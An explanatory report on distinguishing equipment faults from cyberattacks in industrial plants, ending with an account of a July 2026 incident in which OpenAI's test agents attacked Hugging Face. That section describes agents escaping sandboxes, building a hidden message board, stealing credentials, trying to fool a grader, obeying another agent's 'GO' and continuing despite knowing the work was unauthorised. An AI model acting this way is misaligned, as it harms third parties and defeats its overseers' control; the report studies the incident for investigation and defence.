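Some accidents happen although every part works. If the set point at Oldsmar had stayed at 11,100, the equipment would have added far too much lye without any fault of its own. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers such cases, because analysts who use it look for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, describe four steps:

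1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent. They identify the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to those losses, and the constraints that would prevent them.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls each process, with which commands and which feedback.
3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command that the situation requires or give one that causes harm. It may also give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
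4. They work out why the controller might act in that way, and why a safe command might have no effect or the wrong one.

Kolb and colleagues apply this to a locked door. A person controls the lock, which controls whether the door can open. The safety constraint is that the person must be able to unlock the door in a fire, and the security constraint is that nobody can enter without permission. Someone can violate the security constraint by turning the lock while the door is open, which keeps the door from closing and lets anyone walk in. The lock worked correctly, so a fault tree that contained only broken parts would not include this case.

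Such an analysis could include an AI controller, since analysts don't have to assume that the controller is broken. In the fourth step, they could list a mistake, misalignment and tampering as possible causes of a dangerous chlorine dose. After an incident, all three would stay on the list until someone found evidence against them.

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced in 2013, applies the same four steps to security. Analysts begin with vulnerabilities instead of hazards, and try to remove them without first predicting who might attack. Yu and colleagues compare this to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. Analysts therefore don't have to estimate how often attacks happen, but this leaves investigators without a base rate for attacks. Investigators also need to identify the attacker, which the method doesn't address.

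Ivo Friedberg and colleagues developed STPA-SafeSec, which combines the safety and security versions of STPA, and tried it on microgrids, small power grids that can run separately from the main one. The method adds explicit security constraints and connects the abstract control loops to the real devices and networks that carry them out. That connection would be useful after an incident, because investigators need to know which computer sent a command and which cable or radio link carried it.

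Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis*, found problems when they applied STPA-Sec to a vehicle system. As Yu and colleagues summarize them, the method offered little guidance on how someone might deliberately cause an unsafe action. It also left out data exchanges not directly involved in controlling the vehicle, and security goals such as confidentiality. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* concludes that STPA-Sec works best while engineers are still developing a system's concept, and isn't enough on its own.

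An analysis that leaves out confidentiality can miss how an attacker uses information to prepare, even though stolen information doesn't directly operate a plant's equipment. At Maroochy, Boden could send convincing commands partly because he knew the system and had the contractor's configuration program. Neither would appear in a diagram of the pumps and their controls.

Yu and colleagues proposed diagramming the flow of data instead of the control loops. They tried both approaches on a system that lets drivers unlock a car with a smartphone, and the data diagram revealed more problems with information. They suggest using their approach alongside the other versions of STPA. They also cite a comparison on software updates for cars, in which STPA-Sec identified more hazards than another method, CHASSIS. These results suggest that analysts who use only one diagram would miss something.

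### Standards and separate teams

Several standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring safety and security engineers together. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries, from the first study of hazards to the system's removal. It strongly recommends keeping the safety system completely separate from the ordinary controls, including the sensors, valves and power supplies. The 2016 edition also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

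IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. One part, IEC 62443-4-1, sets requirements for developing products securely. IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, gives guidance on applying the IEC 62443 series together with IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which IEC 61511 builds. The report sets no requirements of its own. Tantawy and colleagues mention similar standards for nuclear plants and aircraft.

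Companies can follow these standards without merging the two analyses. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* argues against merging them, pointing out that industry had not widely adopted any unified method. Security teams are often small and may be unable to attend every meeting a joint analysis requires. Several major security patches may also come out during a single analysis, so the result could be out of date before anyone uses it.

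The framework instead lets each team keep its own methods and exchange specific information at agreed points. For instance, a security team might tell the safety engineers about a new way to reach a controller, and the engineers would check which of their assumptions it affects. Separate analyses are easier to update than one large model, but this approach works only if each team recognizes what the other needs to know.

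Cyber LOPA is a joint method, but the teams using it work in much the same way. The safety team identifies the hazards, the security team estimates the attack probabilities, and the safety team uses those probabilities to design the safety system. The security team then checks the design and may send it back, as in the reactor example. The formula specifies exactly which numbers the teams need to exchange, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

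### When safety and security conflict

A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. When Kolb and colleagues modeled this door in Alloy, a language for checking designs automatically, any rule that guaranteed an escape either violated the security requirement or assumed the building would never burn. In another language, Event-B, the two requirements were compatible only if a fire and a burglary never happened together. The software could prove the conflict, but people still had to decide which risk to accept.

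Safety and security also conflict in industrial plants and hospitals. Extra connections help engineers monitor a power plant's safety remotely, but they also give intruders more ways in. A password that protects patients' records can delay a doctor in an emergency. Safety certification requires documents that clearly explain how a system protects itself, and an attacker could use them to find its weaknesses.

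Some measures serve both safety and security. In Kriaa's pipeline model, each local controller can stop its pump or close its valve when the pressure suggests a break, without waiting for the control center. Engineers would install this function to protect against accidents, but an attacker would also have to defeat it, and the calculated risk of pollution was higher without it. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, an earlier study of the pipeline, also covers a simple case in which safety and security requirements conflict. In such a case, engineers can quantify both risks and choose the option with the lower total, although the quality of that choice depends on how accurately they estimate the attack risk.

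These conflicts can also confuse an investigation. Many doors unlock automatically when a fire alarm sounds, so a burglar can set off the alarm to get in. An engineer who tested the lock afterwards would find that it had worked as designed.

### From the 2021 survey to self-adaptive systems

Kolb and colleagues found that half of the 14 methods they surveyed combined fault trees with attack trees, which let analysts put faults and attacks in the same diagram. None of the methods had introduced a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a new measure of the trade-off between them. Only five could represent all the main relationships, including conflict and mutual reinforcement. The published examples were also small. The largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates, and the researchers found no large case study that covered safety and security together, although there were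 many of each separately.

Larger trees are hard to draw by hand, and they become outdated when the system changes. Pekaric and colleagues addressed both problems with software that generates attack-fault trees semi-automatically. It uses a description of the system's components and data flows, along with public databases of vulnerabilities. They designed it for self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and change their own behavior. A self-adaptive drone might abandon its mission and fly home when the risk becomes too high. When the drone switches components on or off, the software can generate a new tree and recalculate the risk.

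In tests, the software produced attack-fault trees quickly enough for use while a system was running, and experts at a workshop considered it relevant to their work. But these trees describe possible hazards and cannot represent the state of the system. Pekaric and colleagues therefore limited the software to changes in components and data flows, which a new tree can reflect. They also included only attacks that could make the system fail, so data theft would not appear unless it led to a failure.

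A self-adaptive system can rearrange its own components, so a tree generated after a crash may describe a different arrangement from the one that crashed. Investigators would need to know which components were active at the time.

### Using the analyses after an incident

The most useful product for an investigator is probably the list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that can cause the accident. In the locked-door example, "fire" and "door locked" form one such set. Investigators can rule out a set by showing that one of its events did not happen.

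A joint tree might have helped at Petro Rabigh, where the first review left out cybersecurity. For an unexpected shutdown, the tree would have listed both an attack on the controller and a failed processor as possible causes, and someone would have had to give a reason for ruling out the attack. But the plant's staff also ignored alerts that were already on their screens, so they might have ignored an entry in the tree too.

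A tree contains only the causes its analysts thought of. A tree based on earlier European blackouts could easily have left out the excessive voltage behind the Iberian blackout. Investigators who assumed the tree was complete might have ruled out every fault in it and wrongly concluded that the cause was an attack.

Even a complete list can mislead someone who expects a single cause. In the combined scenario of Kriaa's pipeline model, an attacker disables the protection system, fails to break the pipe and gives up. The pipe later breaks by accident, and nothing stops the spill. An engineer who examined only the pipe would correctly conclude that it broke by accident, and might replace it without noticing that the protection system was still disabled.

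## Experiments in separating faults from attacks using plant data

A fault tree or a diagram of control loops gives an investigator a list of possible causes. Choosing among them requires evidence from the plant, much of which may be gone before anyone looks for it. Researchers have tried to help with software that recognizes faults and attacks from plant data, but have tested it mostly on simulated plants.

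### What a plant records

Suppose the pressure in a system rises because a valve has closed. An operator may have closed it by hand, or malware may have changed a value in the PLC. Salfati and Pease (2022), in *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, use this example to explain why investigators need the operators' logbook as well as digital data. Their framework, which NIST published, covers these kinds of evidence among others:

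| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may be missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Controller logic and project files | Whether someone changed the program | Engineers need a verified older copy for comparison |
| Process history | When measurements and set points changed | It may contain false values if someone altered the controller |
| Screen recordings | What operators saw and did | Someone must have started recording before the incident |
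| Operators' logbook | Manual actions, maintenance and shift changes | Staff may not have written everything down |
| Network traffic | Which computer sent a command | Full recordings take more storage than some organizations have |
| Remote-access logs | Who connected, and for how long | Intruders have a strong reason to delete or alter them |
| Computer memory | Which programs were running | A restart erases it |

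Many industrial devices have no permanent storage and keep their logs in memory. When the memory fills, new entries replace the oldest. A loss of power erases the whole log, which Schneider said happened to the processors from Petro Rabigh.

Salfati and Pease recommend collecting the most volatile data first, generally starting with a processor's temporary storage and ending with archived media. They allow exceptions, for instance if someone is about to overwrite a hard drive. They also recommend sending logs to a second machine as they are created. An intruder who deletes entries on one machine may not know about the other, and comparing the two copies can show what the intruder wanted to hide. The machines' clocks must be synchronized, or investigators can't tell whether a login came before or after a valve moved.

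All this works best if the plant collects data every day, because nobody can record past traffic, and some malware becomes less active when it detects that someone has started collecting evidence.

### Deciding when to suspect an attack

Malfunctions are much more common than attacks in OT, and the two usually start with similar symptoms. Salfati and Pease describe two extreme responses. A company can treat every malfunction as a possible attack, which will exhaust its security staff with false alarms, or treat them all as ordinary repairs and miss the early stages of a real attack.

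Their framework is designed to avoid both. It has six phases: routine operation, initial identification, technical handling, response to a cyber incident, the end of the incident, and closer monitoring afterwards. Most malfunctions should not go beyond technical handling.

When control-room staff notice a malfunction, the maintenance team starts a basic analysis and tells the security center, which monitors the same equipment for anything unusual. The two teams check whether the malfunction is a known one, whether anyone has recently done maintenance, and whether the symptoms match any security alerts. The plant returns to routine only if both teams agree on an ordinary explanation. If they can't agree or can't fix the problem, support engineers inspect the system more closely, again with the security center. If that doesn't settle it, managers decide whether to declare a suspected cyber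 incident. Engineers can skip the inspection when an attack is obvious, for example when ransomware has locked several workstations.

Under this procedure, someone from security at Petro Rabigh would have had to accept the mechanical explanation before the plant restarted in June 2017. But two teams can agree on the wrong answer, and the framework is guidance, so it has no measured error rate.

Operators also want to restart quickly, but investigators want time. Salfati and Pease suggest copying the data fast and studying it in a separate laboratory. But copied data is static, and a PLC program can be hard to understand without watching its signals change as the plant runs.

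### Detecting an anomaly and locating it

Software can detect an anomaly without identifying its cause. A typical detector learns from normal operation to predict the next reading of every sensor and actuator, and raises an alarm if the total difference between the predicted and actual readings is too large. This needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), labelled attack data are extremely scarce and quickly become outdated.

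An anomaly detector's alarm doesn't show the operator which device to examine. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested eight methods that estimate how much each sensor or actuator contributed to the alarm, so that an operator can start with the highest-ranked one. Earlier results had looked promising, but they came from very few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai examined ten of the 32 attacks in a dataset and traced eight to the right place, and Hwang and Lee tested only two.

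Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators to test methods for identifying the manipulated device. Some came from two real water systems in Singapore, whose operators had attacked them on purpose, and the rest from a simulated chemical plant. Picking the device with the largest prediction error worked poorly. More elaborate methods did better, but only if they used data from the moment the manipulation began. In practice, detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or much later, and the device rankings computed at those times were inaccurate.

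A late alarm is hard to trace partly because controllers react to false readings. If someone falsifies a tank's level, the pumps respond, and soon many readings are unusual. Combining several methods gave better rankings than any single one, and Fung and colleagues see potential for using the methods after an incident, when there is more time.

Even a perfect ranking would only identify the affected device. All the anomalies in this test were deliberate manipulations, so the methods never had to distinguish a falsified sensor from a broken one. In the framework from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis*, software detects the anomaly from measurements, and a language model then interprets the evidence and explains it to the operator.

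### Classifiers trained on labelled events

Software can also learn to tell faults from attacks by training on labeled examples of both. Borges Hink and colleagues published a study of this approach in power systems in 2014. *Machine Learning to detect cyber-attacks* (2023) later compared three standard algorithms on the same kind of problem and found that random forest, which combines many decision trees, worked best. Intriago and Zhang (2021), in *Online Dictionary Learning Based Fault and Cyber Attack Detection for Power Systems*, used a classifier that keeps learning as data arrive. They tested it on five kinds of event from a small simulated grid: short circuits, line maintenance, false commands to disconnect equipment, changed relay settings and false data. It outperformed the best earlier method they compared it with.

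In *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues ran a more detailed test at Georgia Tech. They simulated a small grid with solar panels and batteries, and recorded voltages and currents 4,800 times a second. They tested how well 12 classifiers could distinguish normal operation, 11 kinds of electrical fault and six attacks that distorted measurements or their timing. The best two were right 99.88% of the time.

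That figure comes from an easy test. Each fault or attack happened only once in the training recording, for half a second, and the researchers randomly set aside 20% of the samples for testing. The classifiers were therefore tested on the same events they had learned from, often on samples taken a fraction of a millisecond from a training sample.

A second test used a separate six-second recording with three faults and two attacks. The classifiers had to process it as a stream and could leave samples unclassified if their confidence was below 60%. Three neural networks classified 98% to 99% of the recording, while random forest classified only 48.7% and a similar method, Extra Trees, 10.8%. Random forest and Extra Trees were right about every faulty or attacked sample they classified, and the best neural network was right about 99.7% of those it classified. That network took about 60 milliseconds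 on average, too slow for protective relays, which must act within 50 milliseconds, but easily fast enough for an investigator.

If a classifier labels 99.88% of both attacks and faults correctly, and 1 in 100 disturbances is an attack, then by the odds rule a disturbance it labels an attack has an 89% chance of being one. That would be very useful evidence if the accuracy held up at a real plant.

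The classifiers may not perform as well on a different grid. The separate recording came from the same simulated grid and contained only kinds of events the classifiers had already learned. Abukhousa and colleagues note that any change in a grid's layout or operating conditions typically requires retraining. An operator who adds a solar farm could therefore end up with a less reliable classifier and not know it until the next incident.

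New attacks are an even bigger problem. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) took industrial intrusion detectors with reported detection rates above 99%, retrained them with one type of attack left out, and tested them on that type. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. The detectors had mostly learned to recognize particular attacks, although their designers had hoped they would recognize any departure from normal behavior.

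Those detectors only had to separate attacks from normal operation. A classifier that must also recognize faults may mistake an unfamiliar attack for the fault it most resembles. With a detection rate of 14.7%, a result of "no attack" would lower a 1% chance of an attack only to about 0.9%.

### Comparing field readings with computer logs

The classifiers used only electrical measurements, although investigators at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh had determined the cause from computer and network evidence. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence in a study of distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and batteries, which a utility coordinates through management software. Industry analysts already compare the two kinds by hand, but this is slow.

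The method follows a measurement through the software. An incident report might say that a device's power readings were wrong. An algorithm starts from the variables that hold those readings. It works backward through the program to find where the data came in, and forward to find which commands they affected. It then draws the result as a graph and removes the less important points. In the example, this cut the graph from 57 points to 41 (28.07%). An analyst then selects the paths relevant to the incident.

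The next step is to compare three records of the same value: the field measurement, the network packet that carried it and the log of the program that received it. If all three agree but the value is abnormal, the equipment is the likely problem. If the packet and the log agree with each other but differ from the field measurement, someone may have changed the data on the way. If the value arrives intact and then changes inside the program in a way the program's calculations don't explain, someone may have corrupted the program's memory.

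To decide what was abnormal, the researchers sorted past readings from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory into ranges and checked how often each range occurred. They treated values in rare ranges, or outside all of them, as deviations. The choice of ranges matters. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that researchers at RWTH Aachen University listed converting continuous readings into categories as one of three reasons industrial intrusion detection falls short in practice.

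Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases:

| Case | True cause | What the records showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault | The same abnormal reading, 1,972,302, in all three records | Fault |
| 2 | False data | 1,156,740 in the field, but 1,430,308 in the packet and the log | False data |
| 3 | Corrupted memory | Normal readings in all three records, but an unexpected value later in the program | Corrupted memory |
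| 4 | Corrupted memory | A moderately unusual reading in all three records, and an unexpected value later in the program | Corrupted memory |
| 5 | Fault, with a packet also altered | 1,972,302 in the field, but 1,896,739 in the packet and the log | False data |

Case 4 shows why the analyst has to keep investigating after finding a plausible answer. The three records matched the pattern for a fault, and only the later steps in the program revealed the attack.

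In case 5 the equipment had failed, but an attacker had also changed the reading in the packet by about 4%. The three records no longer agreed, so they did not match the pattern for a fault, and the analyst blamed false data. Ahsan and colleagues count this as a false classification. The answer was partly right, because someone had tampered with the data, but misleading, because it left out the equipment failure. A utility that acted on it would secure its network and leave the broken equipment in place.

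In case 5, the field measurement was still abnormal, and anyone who checked it separately would have noticed. The method's weakness there was its rule that recognized a fault only if all the records agreed. A different problem would arise if an intruder tampered with the measuring device itself, because all three records would then contain the same false reading, as they would if the device had failed.

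These cases show that the method can work, but not how often. The researchers invented the sequences of events, modeling them on how such events appear in real systems, and knew the true cause of each. They report no accuracy score and had no comparable earlier method to test against. Analysts still had to choose the relevant paths and interpret the matches. Missing logs or noisy measurements could lead them to the wrong cause, although the method can often cope with gaps in the program's own log.

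### Two detectors in one control loop

Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, looked for a difference between faults and attacks in the control loop. An integrity attack falsifies the data that pass between the plant and its controller. A skilled attacker can alter both the commands and the measurements, so that the readings the controller receives are consistent with the commands it sent. Falsified displays work the same way.

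A conventional fault detector sits beside the controller. It uses a model of the plant to predict each measurement and subtracts the prediction from the measurement it receives. The difference is the residual, r. For a single sensor whose residual normally has variance σ², the detector calculates:

**J = r² / σ²**

The detector raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 9, random noise alone would cause a false alarm about once in 370 checks. At ten checks a second, that is roughly one every 37 seconds, so the threshold has to be higher or the alarm must last for some time before anyone acts on it.

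Xue and colleagues added a second detector at the plant. It contains a copy of the controller, which uses the plant's own measurements to predict the command the controller should send. If a different command arrives, the detector raises an alarm.

A broken pump makes the plant behave differently from its model, so the detector beside the controller raises an alarm. The detector at the plant does not, because the controller still responds correctly to the readings it gets and its commands match those predicted by the copy of the controller. A stealthy attack triggers only the detector at the plant. The false readings look normal to the detector beside the controller, but the commands that reach the plant differ from those the controller would send in response to the true readings.

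| Detector beside the controller | Detector at the plant | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No fault or attack |
| Alarm | Quiet | Fault |
| Quiet | Alarm | Stealthy attack |
| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and stealthy attack |

The researchers tested this only in simulation, using simple models of a drone and an electrical circuit. In the drone model, the detectors correctly distinguished a fault, a stealthy attack and both together. They failed when a fault coincided with a replay attack, in which the attacker sends the controller old measurements. These hid both the fault and the attack, so only the detector at the plant raised an alarm.

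A clumsy attack could also be mistaken for a fault. If someone altered the commands without falsifying the measurements to match, both detectors would raise an alarm, which the table lists as a sign of a fault.

The method assumes that engineers know the controller exactly and that the plant is linear, meaning that its response to two changes together is the sum of its responses to each. Xue and colleagues left nonlinear systems for future work. The detector at the plant also needs the set point, so they considered only set points that were zero or followed a fixed pattern. A waterworks whose operators adjust the chlorine target by hand would need a secure way to send that target to the detector.

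### Attacks that leave no trace in the measurements

No software can find a difference that its data don't contain. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when this happens. In simplified form, they describe a plant with two equations:

**ẋ = Ax + Bu**

**y = Cx + Du**

Here x is the state of the plant, such as its pressures and water levels, and ẋ is how fast that state is changing. The measurements are y, and u stands for unknown disturbances to the process or the measurements. The matrices A, B, C and D describe how these affect one another. An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same measurements without an attack, starting from a different state. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the measurements leave the prior odds unchanged.

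For example, water might flow from an upper tank into a lower one, with a level sensor only in the upper tank. If the lower tank loses water, the upper tank's level doesn't change, so the sensor doesn't detect the loss. A sensor in the lower tank would detect it.

It would not reveal whether a pipe had cracked or someone had opened a drain. The equations include both component failures and attacks in u, so a failure and an attack with the same effect produce the same measurements.

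Attacks are much harder to hide when operators track measurements over time than when they check each moment separately, because a false reading must also fit the readings before and after it. Operators can also add a secret test signal to the process and check that the measurements respond. This can expose a replay attack, since old readings won't reflect the new signal. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that test signals give no advantage against an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at all times. Few real attackers know that much, so the proof describes the worst case.

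Independent measurements reduce the number of attacks that can stay hidden, provided the attacker cannot alter them too. For example, Xue and colleagues showed that, ignoring noise, no attack that only adds false values to commands and measurements could evade both of their detectors at once.

### When the controller is a learned model

None of these experiments tested a plant controlled by a learned model, such as a neural network, but some of the methods should still partly work. For example, investigators could compare the model file with a saved copy, as they do with a PLC program. A match would show that nobody had altered the model since the copy was saved, but not whether the model was already backdoored or misaligned.

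Comparing field measurements, packets and logs could still show whether someone had changed the data before it reached the model. Tracing a value through the model would be less useful. In ordinary software, an analyst can often calculate what a variable should contain, but in a large neural network almost every output may depend on almost every input. The model may also respond to new conditions with commands it has never given before. Some of these will be correct, so an unusual command is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

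A more serious gap is that both detectors could miss a harmful decision by the AI itself. Suppose an AI at a waterworks doubles the chlorine dose, either by mistake or because it is misaligned. The chlorine level rises just as the plant's model predicts, so the detector beside the controller raises no alarm. The detector at the plant contains a copy of the same AI, which chooses the same dose, so it raises no alarm either. The result in the table would be no fault and no attack, which would be correct, but the water would still contain too much chlorine. If the AI's outputs were partly random, the copy might also choose a different dose and trigger an alarm without an attack.

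The detectors check whether the controller is following its design, which is useful only if the design is safe. Engineers can usually write down how a conventional controller should respond to each reading. For a learned model, they may instead have to specify which results are acceptable, such as a range of safe chlorine levels. A level outside that range would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether the cause was a mistake, misalignment or an outsider.

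Saman Zonouz, who worked on the test of 12 classifiers, wants the grid to have "resilience", Georgia Tech reports, so that it keeps operating safely whether an AI system on it fails or is attacked. That would limit the damage during an investigation, but investigators would still need a way to find the cause.

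## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. The intrusion disrupted no physical process, but Hugging Face was in the same position as the operators of a power or water plant that someone has tampered with, because it could see what had happened on its machines without knowing who had done it or why. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16, and did not learn until four days later that the agents were OpenAI's.

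### OpenAI's earlier warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use a weakness in software. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to an internal research model the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to customers, also took part.

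OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all installed software from the same internal server. The agents began using the server to leave messages for one another and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

Staff noticed parts of this before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noted that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

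A week later, the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. An alert on July 5 led responders to an unauthorized user account and signs that someone had gained administrator access to the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and switched to a rebuilt server. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

Both times, the responders correctly identified the test as the source. In July, they repaired the server but did not change the agents' behavior. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was, although the responders in June had already described it. The reaction in June may have been mild because anything that looks like hacking can be explained innocently during a test of hacking skill. Staff at Maroochy could similarly attribute their control system's faults to its being newly installed.

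The repair closed the route the agents had used in June, but they got back on the internet by a different route on July 8 and had set up a new message board by that evening. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring software, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The software was not running on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior.

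### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and access keys and copied some private data and source code. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the break-in.

Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models run by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own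 machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on July 27. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the timeline's count as roughly 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, including 7,677 on Saturday, July 11.

In its first announcement, Hugging Face correctly reported that AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and that they seemed to be running on a framework built for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions.

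Both guesses were wrong, and both made the familiar assumption that a person had chosen the victim and directed the software to attack it. The log could not be used to test that assumption, because the commands that reached Hugging Face's servers would have looked much the same whether a criminal had ordered the attack or the agents had chosen the target themselves.

### How the two investigations met

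OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts on the company's research server. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that afternoon, but they still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

The next day, OpenAI examined files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, which OpenAI does not name. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face also reported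 that, while investigating, it had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same third-party account. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

The server's name was the strongest of the three matches, because an unrelated intruder had little reason to involve an internal OpenAI machine. The other two were weaker. The agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and had also used an exposed credential to enter the third-party account, and an unrelated thief could have found the same credentials. Together, the three matches made it very unlikely that there were two separate incidents.

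| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on Hugging Face's servers? | A detailed log of the intrusion | The agents' side of the events, which OpenAI had not yet connected to a break-in |
| Where did the agents come from? | The name of an OpenAI server | Records of its own tests |
| Had anyone ordered the attack? | Only the commands that the agents sent | The agents' instructions and written reasoning |

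Hugging Face could not have concluded from the server's name alone that OpenAI was responsible. Intruders often work through machines they have already broken into, so OpenAI might have been another victim.

OpenAI could in principle have discovered the attack without help, because its agents had been writing openly about Hugging Face since at least July 10. But its monitors were not reading those transcripts, and its responders were investigating a problem on their own network. The responders learned what the credentials meant only by asking the company that had issued them.

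### Ruling out an outsider

After OpenAI learned that its agents were involved, it still had to consider whether someone else had been steering them. The best public evidence on this question comes from an outside inquiry. Two staff members from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August.

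*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

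As far as the team could tell, all the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks. The instructions told them to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. None of the instructions called for attacking another company.

An outsider could still have steered the agents by posting on the message board. To check how complete their data was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more. This result also makes it unlikely that an outsider wrote more than a small share of the messages.

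The agents steered one another. In a sample of 100 agents, about a quarter had joined the attack at least partly because another agent gave them an assignment or because they were dividing up the work. One agent paused because it recognized that its task did not cover running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The same message from an outsider would have been a prompt injection. No adversary was involved here, but the agent had the same weakness of accepting orders from a source with no authority over it.

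### What the agents wanted

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to ExploitGym and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on July 24, reported questions about how the model had rationalized its behavior. OpenAI promised a technical report.

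Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader.

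The investigators used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also noted that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might study earlier attempts to learn how the grader had treated them.

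Evidence that does not depend on the classifications also supports this account. OpenAI confirms that most of the agents already had the right flag, so they had no need to steal it. They might still have wanted to copy a worked solution to satisfy a grader that checked their method, but many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to find.

By late August, OpenAI's account had moved closer to this one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. It adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct flag because they were thinking about the grader. They were also mistaken about the grader, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. They could have passed without accessing Hugging Face.

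The agents' motive affects how a developer could prevent a repeat. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, keeping the answers out of reach could be enough. If they were trying to deceive the grader, they might still attack any system that could reveal how the grader worked.

Both accounts report that many agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. The team's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The evidence that agents knew this points to misalignment rather than a mistake, although the search for it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

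### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13 and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Their scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and how OpenAI handled the incident.

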